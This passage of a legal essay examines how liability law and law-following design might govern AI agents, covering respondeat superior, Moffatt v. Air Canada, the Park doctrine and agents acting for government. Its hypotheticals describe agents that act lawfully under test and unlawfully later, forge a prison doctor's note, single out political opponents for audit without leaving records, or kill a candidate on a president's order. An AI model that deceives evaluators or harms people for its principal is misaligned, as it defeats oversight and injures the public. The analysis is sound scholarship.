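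Respondeat superior is harder to apply to an AI agent's carelessness. Lawfare's workshop proceedings report doubts about whether a reasonable human is the right standard for a machine that should outperform people at many tasks. One proposal discussed there would find an AI system unreasonable if it causes injuries more often than the people and machines doing the same kind of work do as a group. An agent could pass that test over a year and still make a mistake that no competent clerk would make. A patient injured by that mistake would get nothing, although she would have won against a human clerk's employer.

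The patient could instead sue the hospital for its own negligence. Open Casebook, a collection of law teaching materials, gives the example of someone who hires a pizza driver he knows likes to drive blindfolded. He is liable for any car the driver hits, because hiring that driver was careless. Similarly, a hospital would be liable if it knew that its agent invented lapsed policies and let it keep handling calls. This requires no new doctrine, since California's Civil Code already makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes. But the patient has to prove that the hospital was careless, and in the hospital example it wasn't. Respondeat superior exists partly for such cases, in which a business profits from work that sometimes injures people however well it is run.

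Under strict liability, the hospital or the agent's developer would pay for harm the agent caused, whether or not anyone was at fault. Lawmakers would still have to define which harmful conduct triggers liability. An agent that wins a contract for its principal harms the losing bidder, for example, and nobody thinks the principal should pay for that. The obvious definition is conduct that would be wrongful if a person did it. The Rhode Island bill combined strict liability for developers with a version of this human-equivalent test.

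In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior argues for strict liability through respondeat superior. She compares AI systems to agents under the control of human principals, and O'Keefe and colleagues quote her claim that this is the most accurate analogy for their place in society. Because Lior uses respondeat superior as an analogy, she can adopt its allocation of loss without every element of the original rule, which partly protects her from O'Keefe's objection. She still needs to say which of the agent's acts were wrongs, since employers have never had to pay for everything their employees do. Her proposal also concerns who pays afterwards, so it leaves open what the agent should refuse to do.

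The human-equivalent test is probably the best of these options for ordinary torts. It requires only a modest change to the law, and it gives the patient who lost $2,000 the same claim whether a person or an AI agent phoned her. A legislature could get the same result by making AI agents legal actors, but that would be a much larger change.

### How far liability deters

These repairs all assume that making principals pay will lead them to use better agents. With human workers, the law can deter both the employer and the employee. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a human agent who is authorized to spend $100 on an urgent delivery but spends $150 without good reason. She may have to pay the extra $50 herself. A software agent has no money and faces no penalty, so the law can deter only its principal.

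Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of managing human agents, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may fail with AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at great speed and scale. For example, a supervisor who listens to some of a clerk's calls could not listen to ten thousand calls made by an AI agent in one afternoon, though another program might be able to.

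Insurance weakens the incentive further. Suppose careless disclosures by a hospital's agent cost an average of $50,000 a year in claims, and an extra check on patients' authorizations would cost $30,000 a year and cut the claims to $10,000. An uninsured hospital would pay for the check, because it spends $30,000 to save $40,000. An insured hospital whose premium doesn't change saves nothing and will probably skip the check. The incentive returns if the insurer can tell which hospitals make the check and lowers their annual premiums by more than $30,000.

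Liability makes AI developers and users more careful only if their insurers price the risk accurately or help to reduce it, and participants in a workshop reported by Lawfare disagreed about whether insurers could do this. Insurers seem not to have improved security practices much in cybersecurity, which is arguably a similar field. AI-specific insurance policies are beginning to appear, but insurers may not yet have the data to set good terms. Other participants thought that respondeat superior, or the closely related law of corporate liability, could give private companies enough reason to be careful. Few disputed that liability would deter governments less when they use AI agents than when they use human ones.

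An earlier post by O'Keefe was titled *Law-Following AI 4: Don't Rely on Vicarious Liability*. In the later, milder article, O'Keefe and colleagues say they do not disagree with proposals to make principals liable, and they offer law-following design as a complement where liability protects people poorly. This is the better position. Little more than liability may be needed for a private hospital with assets, a careful insurer and patients who would notice a breach. But patients are much less likely to notice that an agent has passed on their diagnoses, so an agent that refuses to do so is more useful in that case.

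### Whether a duty on the agent lets people off

Some people object to giving AI agents legal duties because they expect companies to use those duties to avoid liability. Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its website's chatbot even though the chatbot had no such duties. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to a grandmother's funeral, that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused the refund. It argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

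In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that a remarkable submission. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot, and awarded C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation. Because the airline itself owed the duty of care, the tribunal did not need to decide whether the chatbot had breached one.

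The submission might sound less remarkable if the law did make AI agents responsible for their own actions, but it would still fail, as it would have if a person in a call centre had given the advice. A call-centre worker is a separate legal person with duties of her own, and her employer is still liable for her negligence. Under respondeat superior, an agent's own liability has never excused the employer, because the employer's liability is based on it.

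The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from citing its autonomy as an excuse. The bill that created the rule, AB 316, became law on October 13, 2025, after the Assembly approved the final text 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The California Federation of Labor Unions supported the bill, and the state's Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet opposed it. The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts describes it as narrow but targeted.

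The statute takes away a defence but gives the patient who paid $2,000 no new claim, so she still has to show that the hospital was negligent or that some other rule makes it liable. The statute might help her if courts came to apply respondeat superior to AI agents. A hospital could then argue that an agent which lied for some purpose of its own had acted outside the scope of its work, as an employee on a frolic does. That argument closely resembles the defence that the AI acted autonomously, but a court would have to decide whether the statute covers it.

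At the workshop, the worry about deflected blame mainly concerned developers. Several participants thought that calling AI agents legal actors would draw attention away from the people who build them, according to Lawfare. Two ideas in the same proceedings lend the worry some support. Under one proposed standard of care, the law would demand less care from a developer the more reasonably its AI system behaved. Also, one stated reason for wanting law-following AI is that an agent may use criminal means to carry out an innocent request, which would make it unjust to hold its principal fully responsible. If courts accepted that reasoning when awarding damages, the victim would bear some of the loss, because the agent has no money to pay.

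Hernandez Delgado raises a different danger in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. An agent may behave lawfully during testing and unlawfully later, and she warns that the scheme could then become a "liability tool" that rewards the appearance of compliance. A developer could present the test results in court as proof that it had been careful.

Yet her own suggestions for making AI agents legally answerable could shield people from liability more directly. She proposes to model them on Spanish entities without legal personality and on British authorized unit trusts, a kind of investment fund. One of her criteria for a good model is that the individuals connected with it are not automatically liable. Fines and damages would be paid from the AI agent's separate pool of assets, such as a reserved computing budget or a stream of revenue. Suppose the pool holds $1 million and the agent does $5 million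 of damage. Under respondeat superior, the victims could collect the rest from the employer. If the pool were the only source of payment, they would lose $4 million unless they could prove that somebody else was at fault. The licensed operator and continuing supervision she also wants might prevent some of the harm, but would not cover the shortfall.

O'Keefe and colleagues want duties on AI agents to add to the responsibilities of developers and principals, and ordinary agency law shows that the two can coexist. Whether they would coexist for AI agents depends on how legislators wrote the rules. The California statute still lets defendants present evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity. No one could sensibly assign a share of the fault to a chatbot today, but if AI agents had duties, a hospital might ask the jury to assign 60 percent of the fault to its AI billing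 agent, and then dispute that it had to pay that share. A legislature could prevent this by providing that any fault assigned to an AI agent counts as its principal's.

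## When an individual answers for an organization's duty

The Illinois court found Eric Lindsay not liable because the duty to check on Lorenzo Hamilton belonged to the insurer. Criminal law is sometimes stricter. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a US court can convict an executive of an offence committed several levels below him in the company, even if he took no part in it and didn't know about it. German law can go further and give the person who runs a company the company's own legal status. These rules are better precedents for imputing duties than anything in ordinary agency law, but they were made for people, who, unlike AI agents, can be imprisoned.

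### Drugs, a warehouse and eggs

The doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of a Buffalo company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury couldn't agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. An appeals court threw out the conviction because it thought only the company had broken the law.

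The Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a company can act only through people, so everyone with a "responsible share" in the unlawful shipment is guilty. It admitted that this would be hard on some of them, but preferred to put the hardship on people who could at least find out what the law required rather than on customers who could not protect themselves. It refused to define who has a responsible share and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that Congress had not clearly authorized courts to convict a man for an act he neither did nor knew of.

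Most of the detail comes from John Park's case, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1975. Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found rodent droppings throughout the Baltimore warehouse, and in March 1972 they found it cleaner but still not free of rodents. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to dependable subordinates and didn't believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

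The Court upheld the conviction and said prosecutors must prove that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They do not have to prove that he knew of the violation. His title alone isn't enough to convict him, and he can defend himself by claiming that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. If he offers some evidence of that, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had that power.

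Park never asked for a jury instruction on powerlessness, and the Court hinted that one might not have helped him. Even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, Park might still have been able to keep 16 warehouses clean. The Philadelphia letter also counted against him, because it gave him notice that his system of delegation was failing.

The Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016) has the worst facts. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the company's eggs made about 56,000 Americans ill with salmonella in 2010. Inspectors found live and dead rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters in one building. Employees had bribed an inspector to release eggs he had held back.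 Both DeCosters pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, but agreed that they had enough authority to detect and stop the sales. The judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

### Whether the officer must be at fault

A first offence under the Act is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison. A second offence, or one committed with intent to defraud or mislead, is punishable by up to three years. Neither Dotterweich nor Park went to prison, so the question of whether the doctrine is fair became more urgent when the DeCosters received prison sentences.

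The DeCosters argued that the Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids prison for a crime that someone else committed, as several courts had said about vicarious liability. The Eighth Circuit majority replied that an officer's liability is not vicarious, because he answers for his own failure to prevent or remedy the violation. Judge Gruender read *Park* as requiring negligence, and he agreed with the result only because the trial judge had found the DeCosters negligent. Judge Beam dissented because he thought prison required a guilty mind, and the government had conceded that nobody at the company knew the eggs were contaminated. So two of the three judges had serious doubts about imprisoning an officer who was not personally at fault. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

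Lawyers still disagree about how strict the doctrine is. Hogan Lovells' *White House issues executive order limiting criminal enforcement of regulatory offenses* describes *Park* as imposing strict criminal liability, which would mean an officer could not defend himself by showing that he took reasonable care. The law firm adds that prosecutors have used the doctrine regularly over the past decade. They may use it less after President Trump's 2025 executive order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, in which he complained that nobody knows how many crimes the federal regulations contain. According to *Changes in Approach to Criminal Liability*, by Johnson, Bienvenu and colleagues, the order calls strict-liability offences "generally disfavored" and encourages agencies to consider civil or administrative enforcement instead. Faegre Drinker's *Is this the death knell of strict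 liability crimes* suggests that the FDA could rethink which cases it refers to prosecutors. The order leaves the statute and *Park* in place.

The doctrine also covers only a small part of the law, mainly food and drug law. Congress has included "any responsible corporate officer" among those who can commit crimes under the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act, though the water-pollution crimes generally require negligence or knowledge. None of the four test cases falls under the doctrine.

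The responsible corporate officer doctrine differs from respondeat superior. The warehouse workers' employer was Acme, not Park, and Acme's guilt did not depend on his. An employer who chose a careful driver and supervised her must still compensate a cyclist she hits, whereas an officer who had no power to prevent the violation is not guilty.

The Act forbids anyone to cause the adulteration of food held for sale, and the Court held that a person with enough authority can cause it by doing nothing. Park's duty therefore came from the statute together with his own authority, and was not passed down from his company. This makes the doctrine a weaker precedent for imputing a principal's duties than it first appears. It mainly shows that a person's power over a situation can determine how much the law requires of him.

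### Putting the organization's duty on one person

Section 2.07(6)(b) of the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, does impute an organization's duty to its agent. It applies where the law requires an organization to do something and one of its agents has primary responsibility for doing it. If that agent recklessly fails to do it, he is guilty to the same extent "as if the duty were imposed by law directly upon himself". The Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Liability of organizations and certain related persons* (2010) contains the same rule word for word. Hawaii has a similar rule, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-228* explains that an agent should not escape personal liability just because he acted for the organization.

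Suppose the law makes it a crime for a hospital not to report certain infections, and the hospital has put a nurse in charge of the reports. If she knows that many reports are waiting to be filed and leaves for a two-week holiday, she has probably been reckless, and the rule treats the hospital's duty as hers. If she overlooks a report by honest mistake, the rule doesn't treat the duty as hers. Nor does the rule apply to a colleague who knew about the unfiled reports but wasn't responsible for them.

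The rule covers only duties to act. A neighbouring paragraph makes an agent accountable for what he does for an organization as if he had done it on his own behalf. Read literally, that paragraph doesn't extend a ban that binds only employers to a recruiter, because a recruiter acting on her own behalf is not an employer. The Code therefore makes an agent answer for the hospital's duty to report infections, but it doesn't explicitly do the same for a prohibition that applies only because of the organization's status.

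Section 14 of the German Criminal Code fills that gap. As Böse explains, the code limits criminal liability to natural persons because the legislators of 1870 thought that guilt was personal and that a corporation could have none. Without Section 14, a company could have the status that a crime requires but be incapable of committing crimes, while the human who made the decision would lack that status.

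Section 14 solves this by treating the human as having the status. As translated in the University of Nottingham's *Criminal responsibility of legal persons*, a law that depends on special personal characteristics "shall apply to the representative" even if only the company has those characteristics. The rule covers directors and others who legally represent the company. It also covers anyone the owner has commissioned to manage all or part of the business, or "expressly commissioned to perform autonomous duties" that belong to the owner. A similar commission from a public agency counts too.

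### Section 14 and the unpaid contributions

German law makes it a crime for an employer to withhold its workers' social security contributions. Suppose a company in Cologne that fits kitchens runs short of cash, and its managing director decides to pay the timber merchant and keep the contributions back. The company is the employer, and she isn't. Section 14 applies the law to her anyway, because she is the company's legal representative. It would also apply to a head of payroll who had an express commission to handle the contributions on his own responsibility. It wouldn't apply to a clerk who only types in the transfers she is given. The clerk might be guilty of helping, but German law reduces a helper's sentence when the helper lacks the special status on which the crime depends. (The US federal statute that caught Standefer makes no such reduction.)

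Suppose the company gives the same job to an AI agent. The agent can use the bank account and has instructions to decide which bills to pay when money is short, and it pays the timber merchant first. Section 14 doesn't apply to the agent, because it extends the company's status only to a person. The managing director still has that status, but the crime requires intent, and she may have assumed that the agent would pay the contributions. If so, perhaps nobody has committed the crime.

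A legislature could extend Section 14 to AI agents, or a designer could apply the same rule when building one. An agent that decides which bills to pay would then have the employer's duty to pay the contributions, while an agent that only laid out the payslips would not. Section 14 applies even if the act that gave the person authority was legally void, so it would not matter that an AI agent cannot validly accept an appointment.

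A rule like section 14 combines two of the three views. It binds a helper only because of the work the helper has taken on, as on the delegated-function view. But it gives the helper the owner's duties, as on the extension view, rather than the shorter list that a legislature might write for outside contractors. In the earlier case of the patient who asked for her records, an agent with a business associate's duties could send her an excessive bill. Under such a rule, an agent in charge of records requests would have the hospital's duty to respect the limit on fees. An AI agent may also have more duties than the junior employee it replaces, since it may have more discretion than she did.

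### What punishment does for an officer

The Supreme Court held officers responsible because they have the power to prevent violations and can find out about them, they accepted their positions voluntarily, and personal penalties will make them careful. An AI agent can detect and prevent violations as well as an officer can, and sometimes better. Park could not read every cleaning log from 16 warehouses, but an agent could read them all quickly and might be able to stop a shipment in seconds.

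The other two reasons don't apply to an AI agent, because it did not choose its job and a fine or a prison sentence means nothing to it. Legal scholars disagree about whether the law should threaten even people in this way. *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus* (Hasnas, 2019) argues that extending the doctrine would probably increase corporate crime and make it harder to build companies with law-abiding cultures. *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility* (Sepinwall, 2014) defends the doctrine. If Hasnas is right, that is a reason not to convict more executives, but it has little bearing on software, which won't hide evidence out of fear of prison unless someone trains it to.

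In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) consider whether to punish AI systems, because AI can cause harm for which no human is criminally liable. They think there is a coherent case for doing so, partly because it could deter the people who build and use such systems. But they prefer modest changes to the criminal law for humans, along with wider civil liability. That seems right, since any deterrence would have to work through people.

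So a duty modelled on Park's would have to work through the agent's design. That removes the main objection to the doctrine. Justice Murphy and Judge Beam feared that the state would brand or imprison someone who had done nothing wrong, and that unfairness is a large part of why judges worry about how far the doctrine extends. It doesn't arise here, because designing an agent to check for rodents doesn't punish anyone.

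The threat of punishment leaves the officer to work out how much checking is enough. Park could have hired more inspectors, moved the flour or replaced his Baltimore manager, and the law didn't have to specify which. But a developer who tells an agent to show the "highest standard of foresight and vigilance", in the Court's phrase, hasn't yet told it how often to read the logs or when to stop a lorry. Judge Gruender's reading helps because, under a negligence standard, the developer can at least try to work out what a careful person with the same information and powers would have done.

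### Holding the person who deployed the agent

A more immediate use of the doctrine, which requires no new law, is to hold executives responsible for what their companies' AI agents do. It suits cases in which an AI agent causes a violation that no human knew about, because the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone had a guilty mind.

In April 2026 the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for the first time for relying improperly on AI in meeting its manufacturing obligations, according to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). Manufacturing Chemist reports that the company, Purolea, had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records, and that its quality unit had not reviewed them. Purolea had also shipped drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which would have meant showing that the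 process reliably made the intended product. When inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known of the requirement because, in the FDA's words, its AI agent "never told you it was required" (quoted in Exponent, 2026).

This was a warning letter to a company, not a prosecution. But the company's excuse would be a poor defence for an executive under *Park*, where ignorance of the violation doesn't help. A Hogan Lovells article treats *Park* prosecutions over the use of AI as a real risk.

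An executive might do better to argue that they could not control the agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that humans cannot perfectly monitor or control their AI agents, so holding the human liable may seem unfair and ineffective. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that blame may fall on the closest human regardless of how much control that person had. It cites the Uber self-driving test car that killed someone in 2018, after which prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

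*Park* addresses both concerns reasonably well because it bases liability on who had the authority to prevent the violation. An executive who cannot read each of an agent's million messages can still decide which systems it may use, what it must send to a person for approval, and whether to switch it off. The Court made a similar point about the 16 warehouses. A defense of powerlessness should therefore rarely succeed for the person who approved the deployment, but should often succeed for the employee whose job is to watch a screen. An earlier failure at another site would also put the executive on notice, as the Philadelphia letter did.

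*How to Count AIs* proposes placing AI agents in companies of their own, whose human owners would normally lose no more than their stake. Officer liability would limit that protection because it doesn't depend on ownership. In *Dotterweich*, the Court expressly rejected the idea that only a proprietor could be guilty, so a person with authority over the agent's shipments could be guilty even if his stake in its company was small.

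### Acting without being asked

Most of the duties discussed so far forbid an agent to do something, such as send the list, make the trade or read the messages. An agent can meet these duties by refusing. But if the law requires a report, an agent that does nothing has broken the duty, and a rule that AI agents must refuse illegal orders does not help.

Duties to take positive steps are mostly status duties. Kleinig explains in *Criminal Liability for Failures to Act* that Anglo-American law punishes a failure to act only where the person already had a legal duty to act. A stranger who could easily pull a drowning child from the water usually commits no crime by walking past, while the child's parent does. There are exceptions, such as Vermont's law requiring people to give reasonable help to someone in grave danger. But on the separate-helper view, an AI agent in most of the United States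 would have almost no duty to do anything unasked.

At the other extreme, the Court said the officer in *Park* had a "positive duty to seek out and remedy violations" and, above all, a duty to set up measures that would prevent them. An AI agent with that duty would have to search its principal's affairs for violations. If the duty covered everything the agent had some power over, an agent with access to the company's email, accounts and building controls would have to inspect nearly everything the company did. Few companies would want such an agent, and those that did would have reason to worry about its mistakes.

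Suppose instead that a food company has an AI agent whose only job is to schedule deliveries from a warehouse. While doing so, it opens a pest-control report that mentions fresh droppings beside a batch of flour. Sending the flour would put the company in breach, so on the extension view the agent should leave it off the lorry. It should also tell the warehouse manager why, because otherwise the next shift might load the flour by hand. Both are part of scheduling deliveries properly. The agent should not order a fumigation unless the company has given it that authority. It also doesn't have to search other warehouses' reports for signs of mice, although an agent whose job was to monitor pest control would.

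The Model Penal Code's idea of primary responsibility is roughly the right way to decide which agents should carry out an organization's legal duties. An agent in charge of a legally required task should complete it without waiting to be asked. One that comes across another department's problem should tell a person who can deal with it. As long as the company has put one agent or a human in charge, the idea also prevents a situation where ten agents notice the same droppings and each assumes that another will report them.

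The hardest case is when the manager reads the warning and tells the agent to ship the flour and keep quiet. The agent can refuse to ship it. Whether it should also inform the FDA is a separate question. *Park* doesn't require even a company president to do that; the president's duty is to prevent and correct violations. Reporting duties generally come from other rules, such as the federal law that requires many food businesses to tell the FDA within 24 hours of determining that a food is reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

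If filing those reports is the agent's own job, the case for filing over the manager's objection is fairly strong. The duty is definite, the law names the recipient, and the manager has no authority to order the company to break the law. But a mistaken report does more damage than a mistaken refusal. Suppose an agent checks 10,000 shipments a month, ten of which are contaminated. If it catches all ten and wrongly suspects 1 percent of the rest, it will raise about 110 alarms, roughly 100 of them false. Holding those shipments for an hour while somebody checks them would do little harm, but sending 100 false reports to a regulator could ruin an honest supplier, and a developer can't take them back.

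An agent that has no reporting job is probably better designed to refuse to ship, decline to falsify records, and take the matter to someone above the manager, such as the head of food safety. If that person also overrules it, the agent is in much the same position as a powerless officer. It has used the authority it had, and the people who overruled it can be held liable under *Park*. This protects the public less than an agent that reports outside the organization would, especially if everyone at the top is dishonest. A legislature that wants more protection could require such reports from agents in particular jobs, but it would have to specify how sure the agent must be and who checks the report before anyone acts on it.

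## AI agents acting for government

Nearly all the limits in the US Constitution bind only the government and those who act for it. The best-known exception is the ban on slavery, which binds everyone. Because of these limits, a mayor generally may not delete criticism from the city's page, and a tax office may not choose whom to audit by political party. A shopkeeper may still delete a customer's complaint from the shop's website, and an accountant may turn away clients whose politics she dislikes. If an AI agent working for an official obeyed only the laws that apply to everyone, it could therefore censor people, search their belongings or single them out in ways that no official lawfully may.

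The choice between the three views matters most when an AI agent acts for government, because the general duty not to help with crimes usually covers an official's violation of the Constitution only if it is wilful.

An AI agent built to follow the Constitution has to determine whether its principal is acting officially or privately. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), a Michigan city manager had deleted a resident's critical comments from his own Facebook page, where he posted about both his family and his job. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution applies to an official's social media activity only if he has authority to speak for the state and is using it. An AI agent that ran both a mayor's family page and the city's page would have to treat an instruction to delete a comment differently on each.

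### Searches by private people

The detective in the police case told an AI agent to read the messages on a phone that officers had taken during an arrest. Police generally need a warrant for that, as the Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014), unless the owner consents or there is an emergency. Since the agent is the department's software, the department is conducting the search. A court could exclude the messages from a trial even if the agent had no legal duties.

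The Fourth Amendment does not restrain private people. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), a company dismissed a manager, and people working for it drilled open his safes. His papers ended up with the Justice Department. The Supreme Court let prosecutors keep them because no official had taken part in the break-in. Under later cases, officials may repeat a private search but not go beyond it. When Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel and found white powder, a federal agent could look inside again without a warrant. But when employees of another company opened misdelivered boxes of film, the FBI needed a warrant to run the films through a projector.

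The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so police could avoid it by asking someone else to search. Courts therefore also apply it to private searchers when the government is involved enough. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to private railways that tested their crews for drugs under federal rules, even where the rules merely permitted the tests. Some appeals courts ask whether officials knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the searcher meant to help them or had other reasons. Under either approach, the Fourth Amendment would clearly apply to an AI agent that reads a phone because a detective told it to, even if a vendor runs the agent on its own servers.

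The question is harder when the government did not ask for the search. Suppose a repair shop's AI agent reads every message on a phone while testing it and flags one about a robbery, and the shop calls the police. The police could argue that they may read all the messages because the agent already has. Appeals courts disagree about a simpler version of this problem. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known images of child abuse, and an officer opened them although nobody at Google had looked at them. The Ninth Circuit held that the officer needed a warrant, but other courts have allowed similar searches. If courts treat an AI agent's reading like a person's, private companies could expose far more material to warrantless police searches than their employees would have time to read.

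### A surgeon in a state prison

Quincy West tore his Achilles tendon in a North Carolina prison in 1983. Samuel Atkins, a private surgeon who held clinics at the prison hospital under a contract, treated him with plaster casts. West said Atkins admitted that the injury needed surgery but refused to schedule it. West sued him under section 1983, the federal statute that lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while using state authority. Atkins replied that he was a private doctor and so had not used state authority.

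The Supreme Court ruled for West, a prisoner, in *West v. Atkins* (1988). The Constitution requires a state to provide medical care to its prisoners. North Carolina had given that work to Atkins, a doctor, and West could not go to another doctor. The Court relied on the doctor's function in the prison system, regardless of what his contract said about his employment.

Atkins's case is the best constitutional support for the delegated-function view. It also undermines the separate-helper view, because Atkins was an outsider hired to help and still took on the state's duty. A defender of the separate-helper view could add a rule that an agent working for the government must also follow the Constitution. That would keep the list of laws fairly short, but it would give up the claim that an agent never takes on its principal's duties.

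Public funding alone does not subject someone to the government's legal duties. In *Polk County v. Dodson* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a public defender does not act for the state when she represents a client, even though the county pays her, because her job is to oppose the state. An AI agent that drafts motions for her should be treated the same way, and should not inherit the government's duties just because the government pays for it.

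### What restrains officials now

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law does a poor job of punishing officials who break it, and that replacing them with AI agents would remove much of what restrains them. Immunity protects states from many lawsuits. Qualified immunity protects an individual official unless earlier law had clearly established the right he violated. When an official loses a lawsuit, his employer usually pays. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor they cite, found in 2014 that police officers personally paid about 0.02 percent of the money plaintiffs recovered in the civil rights cases she studied. The workshop proceedings from Lawfare add that officials who commit crimes may hope for a pardon.

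Schwartz's figure also creates a difficulty for the argument, because if officers almost never pay, replacing them with software removes very little financial deterrence. Any larger loss of deterrence has to come from removing the other things that restrain officers. The proceedings list fear of prison, damage to reputation, the unpleasantness of lawsuits and congressional hearings, and personal morality. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, add that some officials report wrongdoing to Congress or the press, which is how the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib came to light. They expect developers to build government AI agents to keep secrets, and they point out that agents may act too fast for a court to stop them and may act online without anyone knowing that the government was responsible.

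O'Keefe and his co-authors give the example of a prisoner who will lose his sight unless he takes medicine every day for a month. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a note in which the prison doctor tells the pharmacy to stop the doses. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages even though he could not have sued the state itself. If an AI agent ran the prison and forged the note, he could not sue it, because it is not a person. In a state with strong immunity, he would get nothing, because there would be no judgment against a warden for the state to pay and the staff who withheld the medicine would have acted innocently.

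The example leaves out the officials who put the agent in charge. The prisoner could sue them, but he would have to show that they were personally at fault, because section 1983 does not make supervisors liable for what their subordinates do. If a county ran the prison, he could argue that the agent's standing instructions were county policy, for which a county can be liable. The forged note also makes the example less useful for choosing between the three views, since tricking a pharmacy into blinding someone is wrong whoever does it. An example in which the agent openly ordered the pharmacy to stop the medicine would distinguish the views better, because the state has a duty to supply the medicine and a stranger doesn't.

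O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine AI agents at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that pick political opponents for audit without leaving any record of a decision to do so. Federal law forbids the president and his staff to request an audit of a particular taxpayer, and it requires any IRS employee who receives such a request to report it to an inspector general. An AI agent is not an employee, so if the request went to an agent instead, perhaps nobody would have to report it.

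### Unlawful even if nobody can be punished

In another scenario from O'Keefe and colleagues, set in 2032, a president who is behind in the polls orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers, and lawyers dispute whether this immunity covers such an order. Even if it does, the killing would still be murder, and a soldier given the order would have a duty to disobey it.

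Because murder is a general crime, an agent designed on any of the three views should refuse. The scenario is a good reason to give agents legal limits, but it doesn't help decide which ones. If the president instead told the agents to search her opponent's phone without a warrant, the three views would lead to different answers, as they do in the police case.

Immunity determines who can be sued or prosecuted, not whether the act was lawful. A court can hold that a search violated the Fourth Amendment and still dismiss the claim for damages because no earlier case had made that clear. A judge can also order officials to stop conduct for which they are immune from damages. An AI henchman could treat a dismissed lawsuit as permission, since its principal lost nothing. A law-following agent should check whether the court found the search unlawful. Sometimes the court won't have decided, because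 since 2009 judges have been free to grant qualified immunity without ruling on whether the official broke the law, which leaves an agent with fewer rulings to rely on.

### When the president says it is lawful

Someone has to decide what the law requires before an agent can follow it, and within the federal executive branch that is the president's job. Clarke and Epps (2025), in *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism*, write that few would dispute that the executive must interpret the Constitution. Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* explains that the president must interpret the laws to fulfill his duty to see that they are faithfully executed, and that his interpretation binds the rest of the branch. He usually leaves this work to the attorney general, who leaves much of it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Courts never review most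 of what the executive does, so the Office's interpretation is often final.

A February 2025 executive order (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025) makes the legal opinions of the president and attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". An AI agent that refused an order the Office had approved would seem to put a software developer's reading of the law above the president's.

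O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments against this objection, but they leave the question open and want an airtight answer. Part of the answer is that the objection applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The president does not interpret the law for a city police department, so the objection doesn't arise in the police case. Even in the armed forces, a soldier must disobey a clearly illegal order, whatever the president thinks of it. And if software refuses an order, the president can still give it to a human official, who then has to decide whether to carry it out. That last point will be weaker if agencies lose the people who could do the work.

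A reasonable compromise would be for federal AI agents to accept the Office of Legal Counsel's reading where competent lawyers could disagree, and to refuse what a statute or binding court ruling plainly forbids. They could record their doubts for an inspector general. Such an agent would not search an arrested person's phone without a warrant unless a recognized exception applied, because the Supreme Court required this in *Riley v. California*. But it might follow the Office even when the Office is badly wrong. In 2002 the Office defined torture so narrowly that it left room for brutal interrogations, and it withdrew the opinion two years later. The 2026 research agenda by O'Keefe and colleagues includes the question of whether the Office, or the legal effect of its opinions, needs reform.

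### Slower adoption

O'Keefe and his co-authors want governments to test whether AI agents follow the law before using them in high-stakes work. They say perhaps the most significant objection is that this requirement would slow governments down. The delay could matter because foreign rivals might not wait, and because a government may need its own AI agents to supervise private AI systems.

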